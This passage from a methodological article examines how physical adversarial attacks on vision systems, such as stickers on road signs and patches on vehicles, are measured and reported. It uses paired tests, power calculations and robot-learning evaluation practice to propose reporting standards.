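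The printer is another obstacle, because the decal uses colours measured on one printer and material. A two-metre decal for a real vehicle would probably come from a larger printer with a different range of colours. The exact colours considerably affected the success rate in the team's simulations, where three randomly coloured palettes with the same number of colours and similar brightness and saturation gave rates from 3.5% to 13.6% on SegFormer-B0.

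Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect on full-size cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the patch and the light. There were 5,783 frames with patches, but they show only three cars. In the car park, the smallest fall was for a white car in sunlight and the largest for a blue car in shade, so the effects of car and lighting can't be separated.

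Du and colleagues tested random-pattern patches only in software. In the simulated car park, a random patch on the roof lowered the score by 51% on average, compared with 88% for the computed patch. A plain sheet on a real roof might likewise have caused much of the drop in score in the physical tests.

Shrestha and colleagues cite the study by Du and colleagues as evidence that patches can transfer from software to real vehicles. They also cite two other studies as independent support for the direction of their own null result. The desert test by Hartnett and colleagues did find no effect, but Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, conclude that patches do transfer to real aerial settings. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values are the same. Shrestha and colleagues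 therefore use the same measurements of three cars as evidence both for and against transfer.

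## Comparing physical success rates with digital ones

When researchers say that an attack transfers from software to the physical world, they are comparing two success rates. These rates are often defined differently, so a gap between them may have little to do with printers or cameras. Woo and Lee, for example, found that patches laid around a car worked best in software, while a patch on the roof worked best physically. For the software test, they calculated the relative drop in the detector's confidence and averaged it over detections. Matching aerial pictures with and without the patch are hard to get, so they scored the physical test by the ratio of two overall averages instead.

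Suppose a patch leaves one confidence score at 0.9 and lowers another from 0.1 to 0. The first measure gives an average drop of 50%, and the second gives 10%. The reversal Woo and Lee found may still be real, but the different measures make it hard to judge. They also took their physical figures from Du and colleagues, so the digital and physical tests probably used different patches.

### One pattern per image or one pattern for every view

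Digital robustness tests usually ask, for each image separately, whether any allowed change fools the model. Write xᵢ for the i-th of N test images, yᵢ for its correct label, f for the model and Δ for the set of allowed changes. A common choice of Δ lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Then

worst-case success = (number of images i where f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ for at least one δ in Δ) / N

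One minus this rate is the robust accuracy, by which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, rank defended classifiers on a public leaderboard.

In a physical test, the team makes the artefact first and then films it under various conditions. Write a for the artefact, c₁ to cₙ for the conditions, y for the object's correct label and g(a, c) for the picture that the camera takes. Then

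average success = (number of conditions j where f(g(a, cⱼ)) ≠ y) / n

In the first formula, the attacker can choose a new δ for every image, but in the second, one artefact has to work in every view. This invented example has three patterns and five views:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | View 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | Fooled | Fooled | – | – | – | 40% |
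| Pattern B | – | Fooled | Fooled | – | – | 40% |
| Pattern C | – | – | – | Fooled | – | 20% |
| Best pattern for each view | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | – | 80% |

The model would look weak in a digital test, with a robust accuracy of 20%, but strong if a team printed pattern C and reported an attack success rate of 20%.

A patch shared across signs can succeed less often than one computed for each sign, even when nothing is printed. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) used software to paste adversarial patches onto photographs of road signs. One shared patch for each type of sign fooled a defended detector on 5.1% of signs, compared with 16.0% when each sign had its own patch.

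On the same views and with the same patterns, average success can never exceed worst-case success. But an artefact may not belong to Δ. A sticker changes a few pixels completely, so a model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail against it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a model that isn't robust to tiny changes almost certainly isn't robust to more realistic attacks either. However, whether a model is robust to tiny changes doesn't determine how often a particular sticker works.

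The denominators also differ, because robust accuracy is calculated over all images, including those the model misclassifies without an attack. The top entry that Croce and colleagues show has an accuracy of 92.23% on clean images and 66.56% under attack, so the attack succeeded on 27.8% of the images the model had classified correctly. This is the figure to compare with a physical test that excludes clean errors, not the overall error rate of 33.44%.

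Some physical tests report the best result instead of an average. *CAAP* (2026), a paper on attacks against palmprint recognition, counts a targeted attack on a person as successful if it works in at least one of 20 photographs. An attack with an independent 10% chance of working in each photograph would therefore score about 88%. *TPatch* (2024) reports the ordinary success rate in simulation but, on the road, the highest success rate in any 150 consecutive frames. Its attack for hiding objects scored 88.4% in simulation and 100% on the road, but because the two figures are measured differently, they don't show that the attack worked better on the road.

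### Thousands of images and fifteen positions

For a digital test with 10,000 images and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±1 percentage point. The art stickers succeeded at 12 of 15 positions, or 80%, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 52% to 96%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the difference between two such rates comes from the physical test. If the digital rate were 90%, using an unlimited number of images instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error of the difference by less than 0.1%.

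Digital papers often omit intervals too, which usually matters less with large test sets. But the leaderboard's top two entries have robust accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%, reported without intervals. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points, more than the difference between them. The difference could still be statistically significant, because both models were tested on the same 10,000 images. It would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 1,240 images were classified correctly by only one of the models, but the two percentages don't show how many such images there were.

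Some publishers now ask authors about their statistical reporting. The checklist printed in *Frame the adversary* (2026) covers whether the main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. It also has a question about what variation the error bars capture, since rerunning an attack on the same images measures a different kind of variation from testing it on new ones.

### A large test of a weak attack

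A large digital test precisely measures how often the researchers' own attack succeeded, but that rate may be well below the true worst case. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random cases are enough to estimate average performance, but not worst-case performance. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore have to search for harmful changes, and when a search fails, a better one might still succeed.

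Better searches have often changed the results. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by more than 10 points. A 10-point error is ten times the ±1-point margin from testing 10,000 images.

The software used to run an attack can affect its results as much as the attack method does. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison of 102 attacks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved, with 100% for a perfect match. One well-known attack scored 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% from another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts.

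*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computing time in ways that can affect both precision and bias. The researchers tested a quarter of the images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of AutoAttack's four parts. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 doubles the margin of error to about ±2 points. Shortening the attack can only make the model look more robust, but the shorter run doesn't show by how much. The researchers argue that vulnerable images usually fail within fewer steps, which is plausible, and they could have tested this with a full-length run on a few hundred of the images.

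Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as fooled if any attack succeeds on it. In the invented table, this gives a success rate of 80%, compared with 40% for the best single pattern.

### Pairing each photograph with a composite

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches keep their effectiveness after printing and use in real scenes. Checking this claim requires a digital test and a physical test that use the same patch, model, success rule and eligible cases, and differ only in the printing and photography. The rates of 51.6% in earlier papers and 6.67% on production cars come from tests that don't meet most of these conditions.

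To compare physical and digital success rates, a team can photograph the clean object, attach the artefact and take a second photograph without moving the camera. Software then pastes the digital pattern into the clean photograph, matching the artefact's position, angle and brightness. The team runs the model on all three pictures and drops any view in which the model fails on the clean one. Each remaining view gives one physical and one digital result for the same attack.

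Suppose 50 eligible views give these results:

| | Physical attack succeeds | Physical attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack succeeds | 31 | 11 | 42 (84%) |
| Digital attack fails | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 32 (64%) | 18 | 50 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 views in which the two results differ. If the physical and digital attacks were equally effective overall, each of these differences would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be

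2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² = 0.006

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version of the test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 12/2¹², from the exact p-value, giving p = 0.003. They compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios and found that the exact version was too conservative and that the mid-p version's false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%.

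The p-value doesn't show how much weaker the physical attack was. For that, write b for the 11 views where only the digital attack succeeded, c for the one where only the physical attack did, and n for the 50 views. The simplest 95% interval for the difference is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 20 percentage points ± 12.4, which runs from 7.6 to 32.4. This is a relative of the textbook interval and has similar faults in small samples. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites a recommendation by Newcombe to use methods based on the Wilson interval instead. One of these gives 6.8 to 32.8 points. The physical attack was almost certainly weaker in this example, but the loss could be small or as much as a third of all views.

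The two overall rates aren't enough to calculate the mid-p value or the simple interval. If the digital attack had succeeded alone in 18 views and the physical attack alone in 8, the totals would still be 84% and 64%, but the mid-p value would be 0.052 and the simple interval would run from 0.8 to 39.2 points.

Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, found this gap in medical research, where only nine of the 20 matched studies they checked reported a correct confidence interval. They show how to recover all four counts from the overall rates, the number of pairs and the p-value when a paper doesn't report the counts.

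Pairing removes differences in view and light between the two tests, but 50 views of one sticker still test only that sticker. The composite can also be wrong, for instance if the software misjudges the shadows. The measured difference then includes the composite's error as well as the loss from printing.

### How many trials it takes to see a gap

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time in software and 70% of the time physically. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the two tests use unrelated trials, the usual formula for the number needed in each is

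n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.2² ≈ 62

where the 0.8 in the first root is the average of the two rates. With 15 trials in each test, the same formula gives a power of only about 27%, so a team would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the attack had transferred without loss. To tell 90% from 80%, it would need 199 trials in each.

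Digital trials take little effort to run, so a team can run more of them than physical trials. If it has run enough composites to know that the digital success rate is 90% under the conditions it will film, an exact test needs only 29 independent physical trials to detect a fall to 70% with 80% power.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the physical and digital results disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a formula for this. If the two results were unrelated, they would disagree in 34% of views, and the team would need about 61 pairs. If they disagreed in only 22%, the team would need about 33. A team seldom knows the disagreement rate in advance, so it should estimate it from a small pilot before choosing the number of views.

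Shrestha and colleagues likewise had too few decal trials to show whether the physical rate differed from the simulated one.

### Simple signs and realistic signs

Physical trials are slow, so researchers have tried to make digital tests more realistic. Hingun and colleagues built REAP, a set of 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, software adjusts a patch to match the sign's angle and brightness. The team compared this with a simpler test, in the style of earlier work, that pastes a standard drawing of a sign at a random place in a background photograph.

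These are the average success rates for a patch ten inches square:

| Detector | Simple signs | Realistic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, defended | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, defended | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, defended | 22.6% | 0.1% |

(The defence is adversarial training, which means training the detector on attacked images. For defended YOLOF on realistic signs, the paper gives 17.7% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test.)

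The simple test overestimated the attack's success in every row, but by such different amounts that no fixed correction would work. In the simple test, the attack succeeded as often against defended YOLOF as against undefended Faster R-CNN, but in the realistic test it fooled Faster R-CNN about three times as often as YOLOF. When Hingun and colleagues compared the two rates for individual sign types, they found no clear relationship. They concluded that success on simple synthetic tests doesn't predict success under more realistic conditions.

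That conclusion is a little strong for choosing between detectors. The two columns rank the six detectors similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but such a small sample is weak evidence either way.

The columns also use different patches, since the team computed each set on the kind of sign it was tested on. When the team moved patches computed on simple signs to the realistic ones, those patches fooled defended Faster R-CNN on 2.7% of signs, so a change of patches doesn't explain that detector's fall from 43.9%. Lighting explains some of the overestimate, because leaving out the brightness adjustment raised the success rate by 14 points against undefended Faster R-CNN and by 23 against YOLOF.

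REAP is still a simulation. To check its realism, the team photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the 44 real patches with rendered ones, measuring errors in corner positions and pixel values. These checks are sensible, but a small error in brightness could have a large effect on a detector's output or none. Running the detectors on the same 44 pairs would have given a table like the one for McNemar's test.

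### Photographs and reconstructed scenes

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared the success of rendered and printed patches. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each scene from about 305 views on average. They then reconstructed each scene in 3D from clean photographs, added the patch to the model, and rendered the scene from the estimated camera position of each photograph of the printed patch. For comparison, they pasted the patch on as a flat overlay, which they describe as common practice.

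| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Reconstructed scene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
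| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Overall, the flat overlay was wrong by only 6.5 points. But in close views from a steep angle, it predicted success in 60% of views, while the printed patch almost never worked. In six of the eight groups, the printed patch did better than the overlay predicted.

Researchers commonly assume that digital robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under physical attack. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) makes this assumption because printing errors and camera noise would probably weaken a real patch. Its bound may well hold, since its digital attacker has the large advantage of computing a new pattern for each image. For one fixed patch, however, Yuan and Zhang's results show that a simple digital test can underestimate physical success.

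Success rates in the reconstructed scenes were much closer to those in the photographs up to 3 metres, but were 15 to 17 percentage points too high beyond that. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this and concentrate on the shorter distances in their later experiments. They also report 99.30% "consistency" with the photographs, but this is only 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. A program that ignored the pictures and reported success at random 46% of the time would score about the same, even though it would disagree with the photographs about half the time.

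The breakdown by distance and angle shows that the reconstruction does far better than such a program. Every photograph has a matching render, so it would be easy to produce the four counts for McNemar's test, which would show how often each pair agrees. All the photographs come from only seven patches on seven objects, so the sample is also small in that respect. If different objects dominate the two groups, this may be why success at steep angles jumps from 0.2% at under a metre to 66.9% a little farther away.

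### Correcting a simulation with physical trials

The best argument for simulation is that it can hold everything except the attack constant. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench* that camera angle and shadows often differ between the photographs used to compare physical attacks. In a driving simulator, they gave 23 attacks the same weather, sunlight and camera positions, and ran more than 8,000 evaluations on 48 detectors, which no team could do with printed objects. This is a good way to compare attacks within the simulator, but results from REAP and AdvScene give reason to doubt that the ranking always holds outside it.

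Robotics researchers use a method that combines both kinds of test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies prediction-powered inference, which starts from a large simulated sample and corrects it with a small number of trials run both in simulation and for real:

estimated physical rate = simulated rate in the large sample + average of (physical result − simulated result) over the pairs

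In the earlier example of 50 pairs, the physical rate was 20 points below the digital one. If the digital attack succeeds in 80% of another 2,000 views, the corrected estimate of the physical rate is 60%, with an approximate 95% interval of 47% to 73%. The 50 physical trials alone give 64%, with an interval of about 51% to 77%, which is hardly any wider. The 2,000 extra views add little precision because the simulation mispredicted the physical result in 12 of the 50 pairs.

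The number of physical trials saved depends on how often the simulation gets individual cases right. If it made the same error in every case, though, a few pairs of simulated and physical trials would be enough to correct it almost exactly. A simulation could match the overall physical success rate exactly and still save no trials if it succeeded and failed in the wrong cases.

The paired cases must be a random sample of all the simulated ones. *Beyond Binary Success*, which applies the same correction with reconstructed scenes, selects them this way. For a road sign, this would mean drawing positions, times of day and weather at random, then photographing the sign in each combination drawn. A team that photographed only the convenient positions would correct the simulation for those positions but would not know its error in the rain or at long range.

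## What a physical attack paper should report

The six cases span nine years and very different targets, but they can be compared on the same points:

| Case | Claim | Independent unit | Units tested | Baseline or control | Interval | Failures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | A classifier reads "speed limit 45" | Drive | Two, plus 15 fixed positions | Clean sign | None | Every photograph listed |
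| Wearables in seven papers | The wearer evades or misleads a recognition system | Wearer | 1 to 10, unknown in one paper | Varies | None in the four papers examined closely | Varies |
| Tape on a speed limit sign | A Tesla's camera reads 35 as 85 | Car | One, tested 43 times | None reported | None | 18 of 43, but none in the video |
| Signs and production cars | Published attacks seldom hide signs from cars | Car | Four | Clean signs | None | All |
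| Patches on cut-outs | New patches beat an older one | Cut-out | Six | Black screen and noise | None | Black-box results left out |
| Decals on model vehicles | No transfer detected, success rate up to 13.3% | Camera pose | Seven, on two vehicles | Clean vehicle | One-sided upper limit | All |

Only the decal team reported an interval, and none of the studies tested more than ten people or vehicles. The studies differ most in how they treat failures, and the newer ones aren't consistently better. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) printed the outcome of every stationary photograph in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the conference version of the stop-sign study. Eight years later, the cut-out team left out a whole set of results.

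Robot learning is a useful precedent because physical trials are scarce there too. Researchers in that field train control programs, called policies, on human demonstrations and test them on real robots. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers in their field often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Their proposals, and two later studies that applied similar ideas, carry over well to physical attacks. All three papers have authors from the Toyota Research Institute, so they show what a well-equipped laboratory can do but are weak evidence of what the field usually does.

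### Settle the claim and the rules first

A paper should name the population its claim is about, because the population determines what the team has to sample. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They divided the combined sales of five brands by the number of cars sold that could have had such a system. But one of the five brands was a decoy that they did not test. By their own sales figures, the four brands they tested account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand was the decoy. Even this range counts every car those brands sold, although the team tested only one model from each. "Four car models from four leading brands" would have been a safer description.

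Shrestha and colleagues worded their claim more carefully, writing that their physical test "did not detect transfer" and that they were not claiming its absence. They also declined to calculate a success rate from the excluded photographs, where one of two eligible pairs had succeeded.

Researchers should define a trial and a success in writing before the first scored trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put down the cup, which tipped over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that somebody else apply them, because a second person will find ambiguities that the first missed.

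In tests on production cars, checking the display at the wrong moment can make an attack look successful when it had no effect. Wang and colleagues found that the cars displayed a new speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign, whereas a stop sign had to appear before the car reached it. Scoring every run by what the display showed on the approach would have counted every speed limit attack as a success, along with every clean speed limit sign. They instead scored each run by whether the car showed the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

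Researchers also need to fix the range of test conditions in advance. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a general-purpose classifier label it as a cash machine. The attack worked from 10 of 14 positions, including all eight up to 20 inches away but only two of the six beyond that. A team that chose its range after seeing these results could have stopped at 20 inches and reported a 100% success rate.

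### Count everything, and say what was counted

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, lists success rate and the decline in the model's accuracy as the two popular measures of a physical attack. Both are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. That number should include pilots, the attempts made while the team was still changing the artefact or the set-up. Pilots don't belong in the success rate, because they tested a different artefact or set-up, but readers need their number and results to judge how much searching came before the published test.

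Even careful studies can leave out details of the trials they exclude. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute ran about 1,800 real-world trials to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. To check the quality of its scoring, the team drew on nearly 2,700 real-world runs. According to a footnote, some of these came from earlier iterations and don't appear in the results. Excluding those runs is reasonable, but a table of what they tested and how they turned out would have been better than a footnote.

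A paper should report how many independent units it tested. Yan and colleagues describe 20 "independent experiments" at each distance and angle, but the label alone doesn't show whether each experiment used a new person, a new patch or just a new photograph. Writing "20 photographs of one volunteer" or "20 volunteers, one photograph each" would make this clear and take no more space.

Raw counts matter even when the percentages are correct. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot flipped and served a pancake in 15 of 18 runs with one policy and 11 of 17 with another. They calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, they found the first policy clearly better. The confidence interval should be exact if each trial is a separate unit, and should allow for clustering if several trials share a wearer,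 site or print.

The clean baseline shows that the system works, and the size-matched control shows whether the computed pattern matters. The control can be very cheap. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) filmed a person from a slowly approaching car. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when they held the patch. Many studies with far larger budgets omit this comparison.

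A failed attack needs a different control, one that shows the artefact could have worked. Wang and colleagues tested their rebuilt attacks under the original conditions. The copies succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, for the first attack, 84.5% compared with 60.5% for the second, and 98.7% compared with 98.8% for the third. This makes it much less likely that poor copies explain the failures on cars, although the copies may still differ from the originals in how well they transfer to other systems.

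A paper should state its rule for excluding trials, when the team adopted it, and the outcome of every excluded trial. The same applies to choosing video frames. Eykholt and colleagues scored every tenth frame of their videos, then tried every fifteenth and saw no significant change. A fixed interval stops a team from picking good frames, and the second interval shows that the first wasn't a lucky choice. A team could also choose the paper's pictures by a rule, such as using the frame from each drive taken at the distance closest to 10 metres.

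Readers also learn more if a paper describes how the attack failed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two robot policies that put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from grasping the bar badly, while the second policy picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. A paper on a road sign attack could usefully report whether the failures came at close range, in glare or at random.

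Finally, the team should release the raw footage and the code that scored it, so that others can apply a different success rule. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that robotics researchers often release training data but seldom recordings of their tests.

All this fits in a paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> We tested whether stickers made by our method cause model M to misread a stop sign in daylight at 10 to 20 mph. We drew 24 car parks at random from 80 whose owners had agreed to take part. At each, we drove past a bare sign, a sign with plain stickers of the same size and a sign with our stickers, in random order within 20 minutes. A drive succeeded if the model gave a wrong label in most frames between 30 and 10 metres from the sign. Under a rule set beforehand, we excluded one site where the model misread the bare sign; our stickers also succeeded there. At the other 23 sites,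 our stickers succeeded 16 times (69.6%, exact 95% interval 47.1% to 86.8%) and the plain stickers twice. We used three patterns, which succeeded at 7 of 8, 5 of 8 and 4 of 7 sites. Before fixing the design, we made nine drives, three of which succeeded. All 72 videos are online.

The interval is wide, and it applies to car parks whose owners said yes. A reader can see both limits immediately.

### What an existence claim needs and what a rate claim needs

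Requiring all of this from a team that has found one working attack would be excessive. One success can expose a flaw worth fixing, as the tape on the speed limit sign did, so the minimum should depend on the claim:

| | "This attack can work" | "This attack works in a stated share of attempts" |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The object, model and conditions tested | Also the sites, people or vehicles the rate applies to, and how the team chose them |
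| Trials | One complete success, with the number of earlier attempts | Every trial after the design was fixed, with pilots listed separately |
| Baseline | The clean object just before and just after | The clean object throughout the test |
| Size-matched control | Only if the claim credits the computed pattern | Needed to say how much the pattern adds |
| Uncertainty | No interval | Counts and an interval for the independent unit |
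| Exclusions | None to report | The rule, the number and the outcomes |
| Footage | The whole run, unedited | All runs, or a random sample if there are too many |

A baseline recorded before and after the attack guards against coincidences such as a passing cloud. One success is enough to prove that the attack can work, but readers will tend to assume it was typical unless the paper reports how many attempts came before it.

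A paper can make both kinds of claim, as long as it doesn't use evidence for the first to support the second. Words such as "reliable", "robust" and "practical" are claims about how often an attack succeeds, even when the paper gives no percentage.

### How many trials to plan

Suppose a team expects an attack to work about 80% of the time and wants a 95% margin of error of ±10 percentage points. It needs

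1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

independent trials. Fifty successes in 62 would give a Wilson interval of 69.1% to 88.6%. Halving the margin to ±5 points takes four times as many trials, about 246.

These numbers refer to independent units, and repeat trials with the same people add less information than trials with new people. If half of the variation in outcomes lies between wearers and each wearer walks past the camera four times, a team needs 155 walks by 39 wearers to match 62 independent trials. With ten walks each, it still needs 35 wearers. It needs at least 31 wearers however many times each one walks.

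High reliability takes more evidence still. To support a success rate above 95% with one-sided 95% confidence, a team needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. (The two-sided convention requires 72.) This is a harsh test, since even an attack that works 99% of the time will fail at least once in 59 trials 45% of the time. A team can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test:

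| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The strictest version has a practical advantage because the team can stop at the first failure. If an attack works 80% of the time, the test would end after five trials on average.

The team must choose a row before testing. Each row is valid on its own, but moving down the table in response to the results gives the attack extra chances to pass. Suppose the team plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93, counting it as a pass if there are no more failures. If the true rate is exactly 95%, the chance of wrongly passing rises from just under 5% to 7.5%. If the team is also willing to go on to 124 trials after a second failure, that chance rises to 9.3%.

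### Learning more from few trials

Many teams will never run 62 independent trials, so the design of the trials they do run matters. They can start by randomising the order of clean and altered runs. If a team tests the clean sign in the morning and the altered sign in the afternoon, the effect of low afternoon sun could be mistaken for a successful attack. Random order makes this unlikely. It also justifies Fisher's test, which assumes that any run could equally well have been a clean or an altered one.

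Researchers can also group runs into blocks that test each condition once under similar circumstances. The Toyota Research Institute team did this by running every policy once, in random order, from the same starting condition. Before each run, the evaluator matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. For a road sign, a block could be 15 minutes of similar light in which the car passes a bare sign, a sign with plain stickers and a sign with adversarial ones. Researchers would then compare the three signs within each block.

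A blocked design partly addresses the concern of Wang and colleagues that the light would change during a longer session. A change between blocks affects all the signs, so the comparison stays fair and the results cover more kinds of light. However, the team has to change signs more often. Three passes by each of 14 signs take 14 sign changes if the team finishes with one sign before starting the next, but about 42 if it goes through all of them in every block.

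An experiment with such pairs needs at least six blocks to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. If the adversarial stickers fool the car and the plain ones don't in all six, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, in 1 of 32 experiments. With five blocks, it would do so in 1 of 16, which is above the threshold.

Repeating a known condition can also reveal that something has changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, it succeeded in none of eight runs from the same positions. Chance is an unlikely explanation (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.002). If the starting positions had not matched, they might have blamed the shirt's placement. An attack team could likewise begin every session with the same sticker at the same spot, and investigate before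 continuing if a previously reliable result disappears.

#### More sites and more artefacts

Many teams film longer at one site, probably because it is easy. Suppose a team has ten hours, setting up at a new site takes an hour, each drive takes five minutes, and half of the variation in outcomes is between sites. The team could make 108 drives at one site, but these would be equivalent to only about two independent trials. Making three drives at each of eight sites would take the same ten hours and produce 24 drives, equivalent to about 12 independent trials.

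Survey statisticians have a formula for the best number of drives per site. With ρ as the share of variation between sites, it is

√((set-up time / time per drive) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

which here is √12, or about 3.5. If only a tenth of the variation lay between sites, the best number would be about ten.

The same reasoning applies to artefacts. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 photographs of 30 types of patch, taken at five light levels, three distances and a wide range of angles. An average of 18 photographs per type is too few to say much about any one type, but the set supports a claim about patches in general far better than 540 photographs of one patch would. The paper also reports why one defence that had done well in software fell behind several others in the physical test, which was that it tended to mistake people for patches.

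The Toyota study acknowledges a related limit. Its uncertainty measures describe each trained policy but leave out the randomness of training, so a second policy trained the same way might do better or worse. A paper that tests one computed pattern many times has the same limit and should report it.

#### Blinded scoring

In the Toyota study, the evaluators didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. This is harder with physical attacks, since anyone can see which person is wearing the adversarial shirt. Software does much of the scoring, which keeps evaluators' expectations out of that part, but people still decide how to crop a sign, whether a flicker on a dashboard counts as a display, and which frames to exclude. Someone who sees only the dashboard footage, with the runs shuffled, can judge the flicker without knowing which sign was outside. The team can write the rules for cropping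 and excluding frames in code.

A second scorer shows how much the results depend on judgement. People who hadn't run the robots rescored about 27% of the Toyota runs. They disagreed with the original evaluators on success in 2.31% of cases and on the more detailed questions in 6.25%. The team then corrected the scores of five runs. An error rate of 2% hardly matters when an attack works 80% of the time, but would matter a great deal for a claim of 99%.

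#### Stopping early without cheating

The extended 59-trial test went wrong because the team reacted to results in a way its calculation hadn't allowed for. A sequential test includes the option to stop or continue in its calculation from the start. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for comparing two robot policies with few trials. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false positive rate, usually 5%. Software then works out, for every possible running score, whether to stop and name a winner or continue. It spreads the acceptable false positive rate over all the points at which the test might stop, so checking after every trial doesn't raise the overall rate.

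In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot folded a towel in 56% of 50 runs with an early version of a policy and 92% of 50 runs with a later one. The three sequential methods they compared would have detected the difference after 17 to 23 runs of each version. In another experiment, the same policy succeeded in 28% of runs under unfamiliar conditions and 80% under familiar ones, and 7 to 14 runs under each condition were enough. But when the success rates were 59% and 68%, 100 runs of each were not enough for any of the methods. Snyder and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 500.

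Physical attacks often aim for large effects, so they are well suited to a test that stops as soon as the evidence looks strong. If adversarial stickers fool a car 80% of the time and plain ones 28% of the time, such a test might need a dozen or so drives past each. Wang and colleagues took about three minutes per drive, so the test would take about a morning. A team that wants to know the success rate to within ten points should keep going, however, because a test that stops early tends to stop on a lucky run and overstate the difference.

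Sequential tests still assume independent trials, and the robot studies don't fully meet that assumption. The 50 towel runs used five starting positions, ten times each. In a shirt-folding test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, both policies always succeeded from three of the five positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Repeated runs from a few positions can show which policy is better from those positions, but they are much weaker evidence about new positions.

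### What venues ask for

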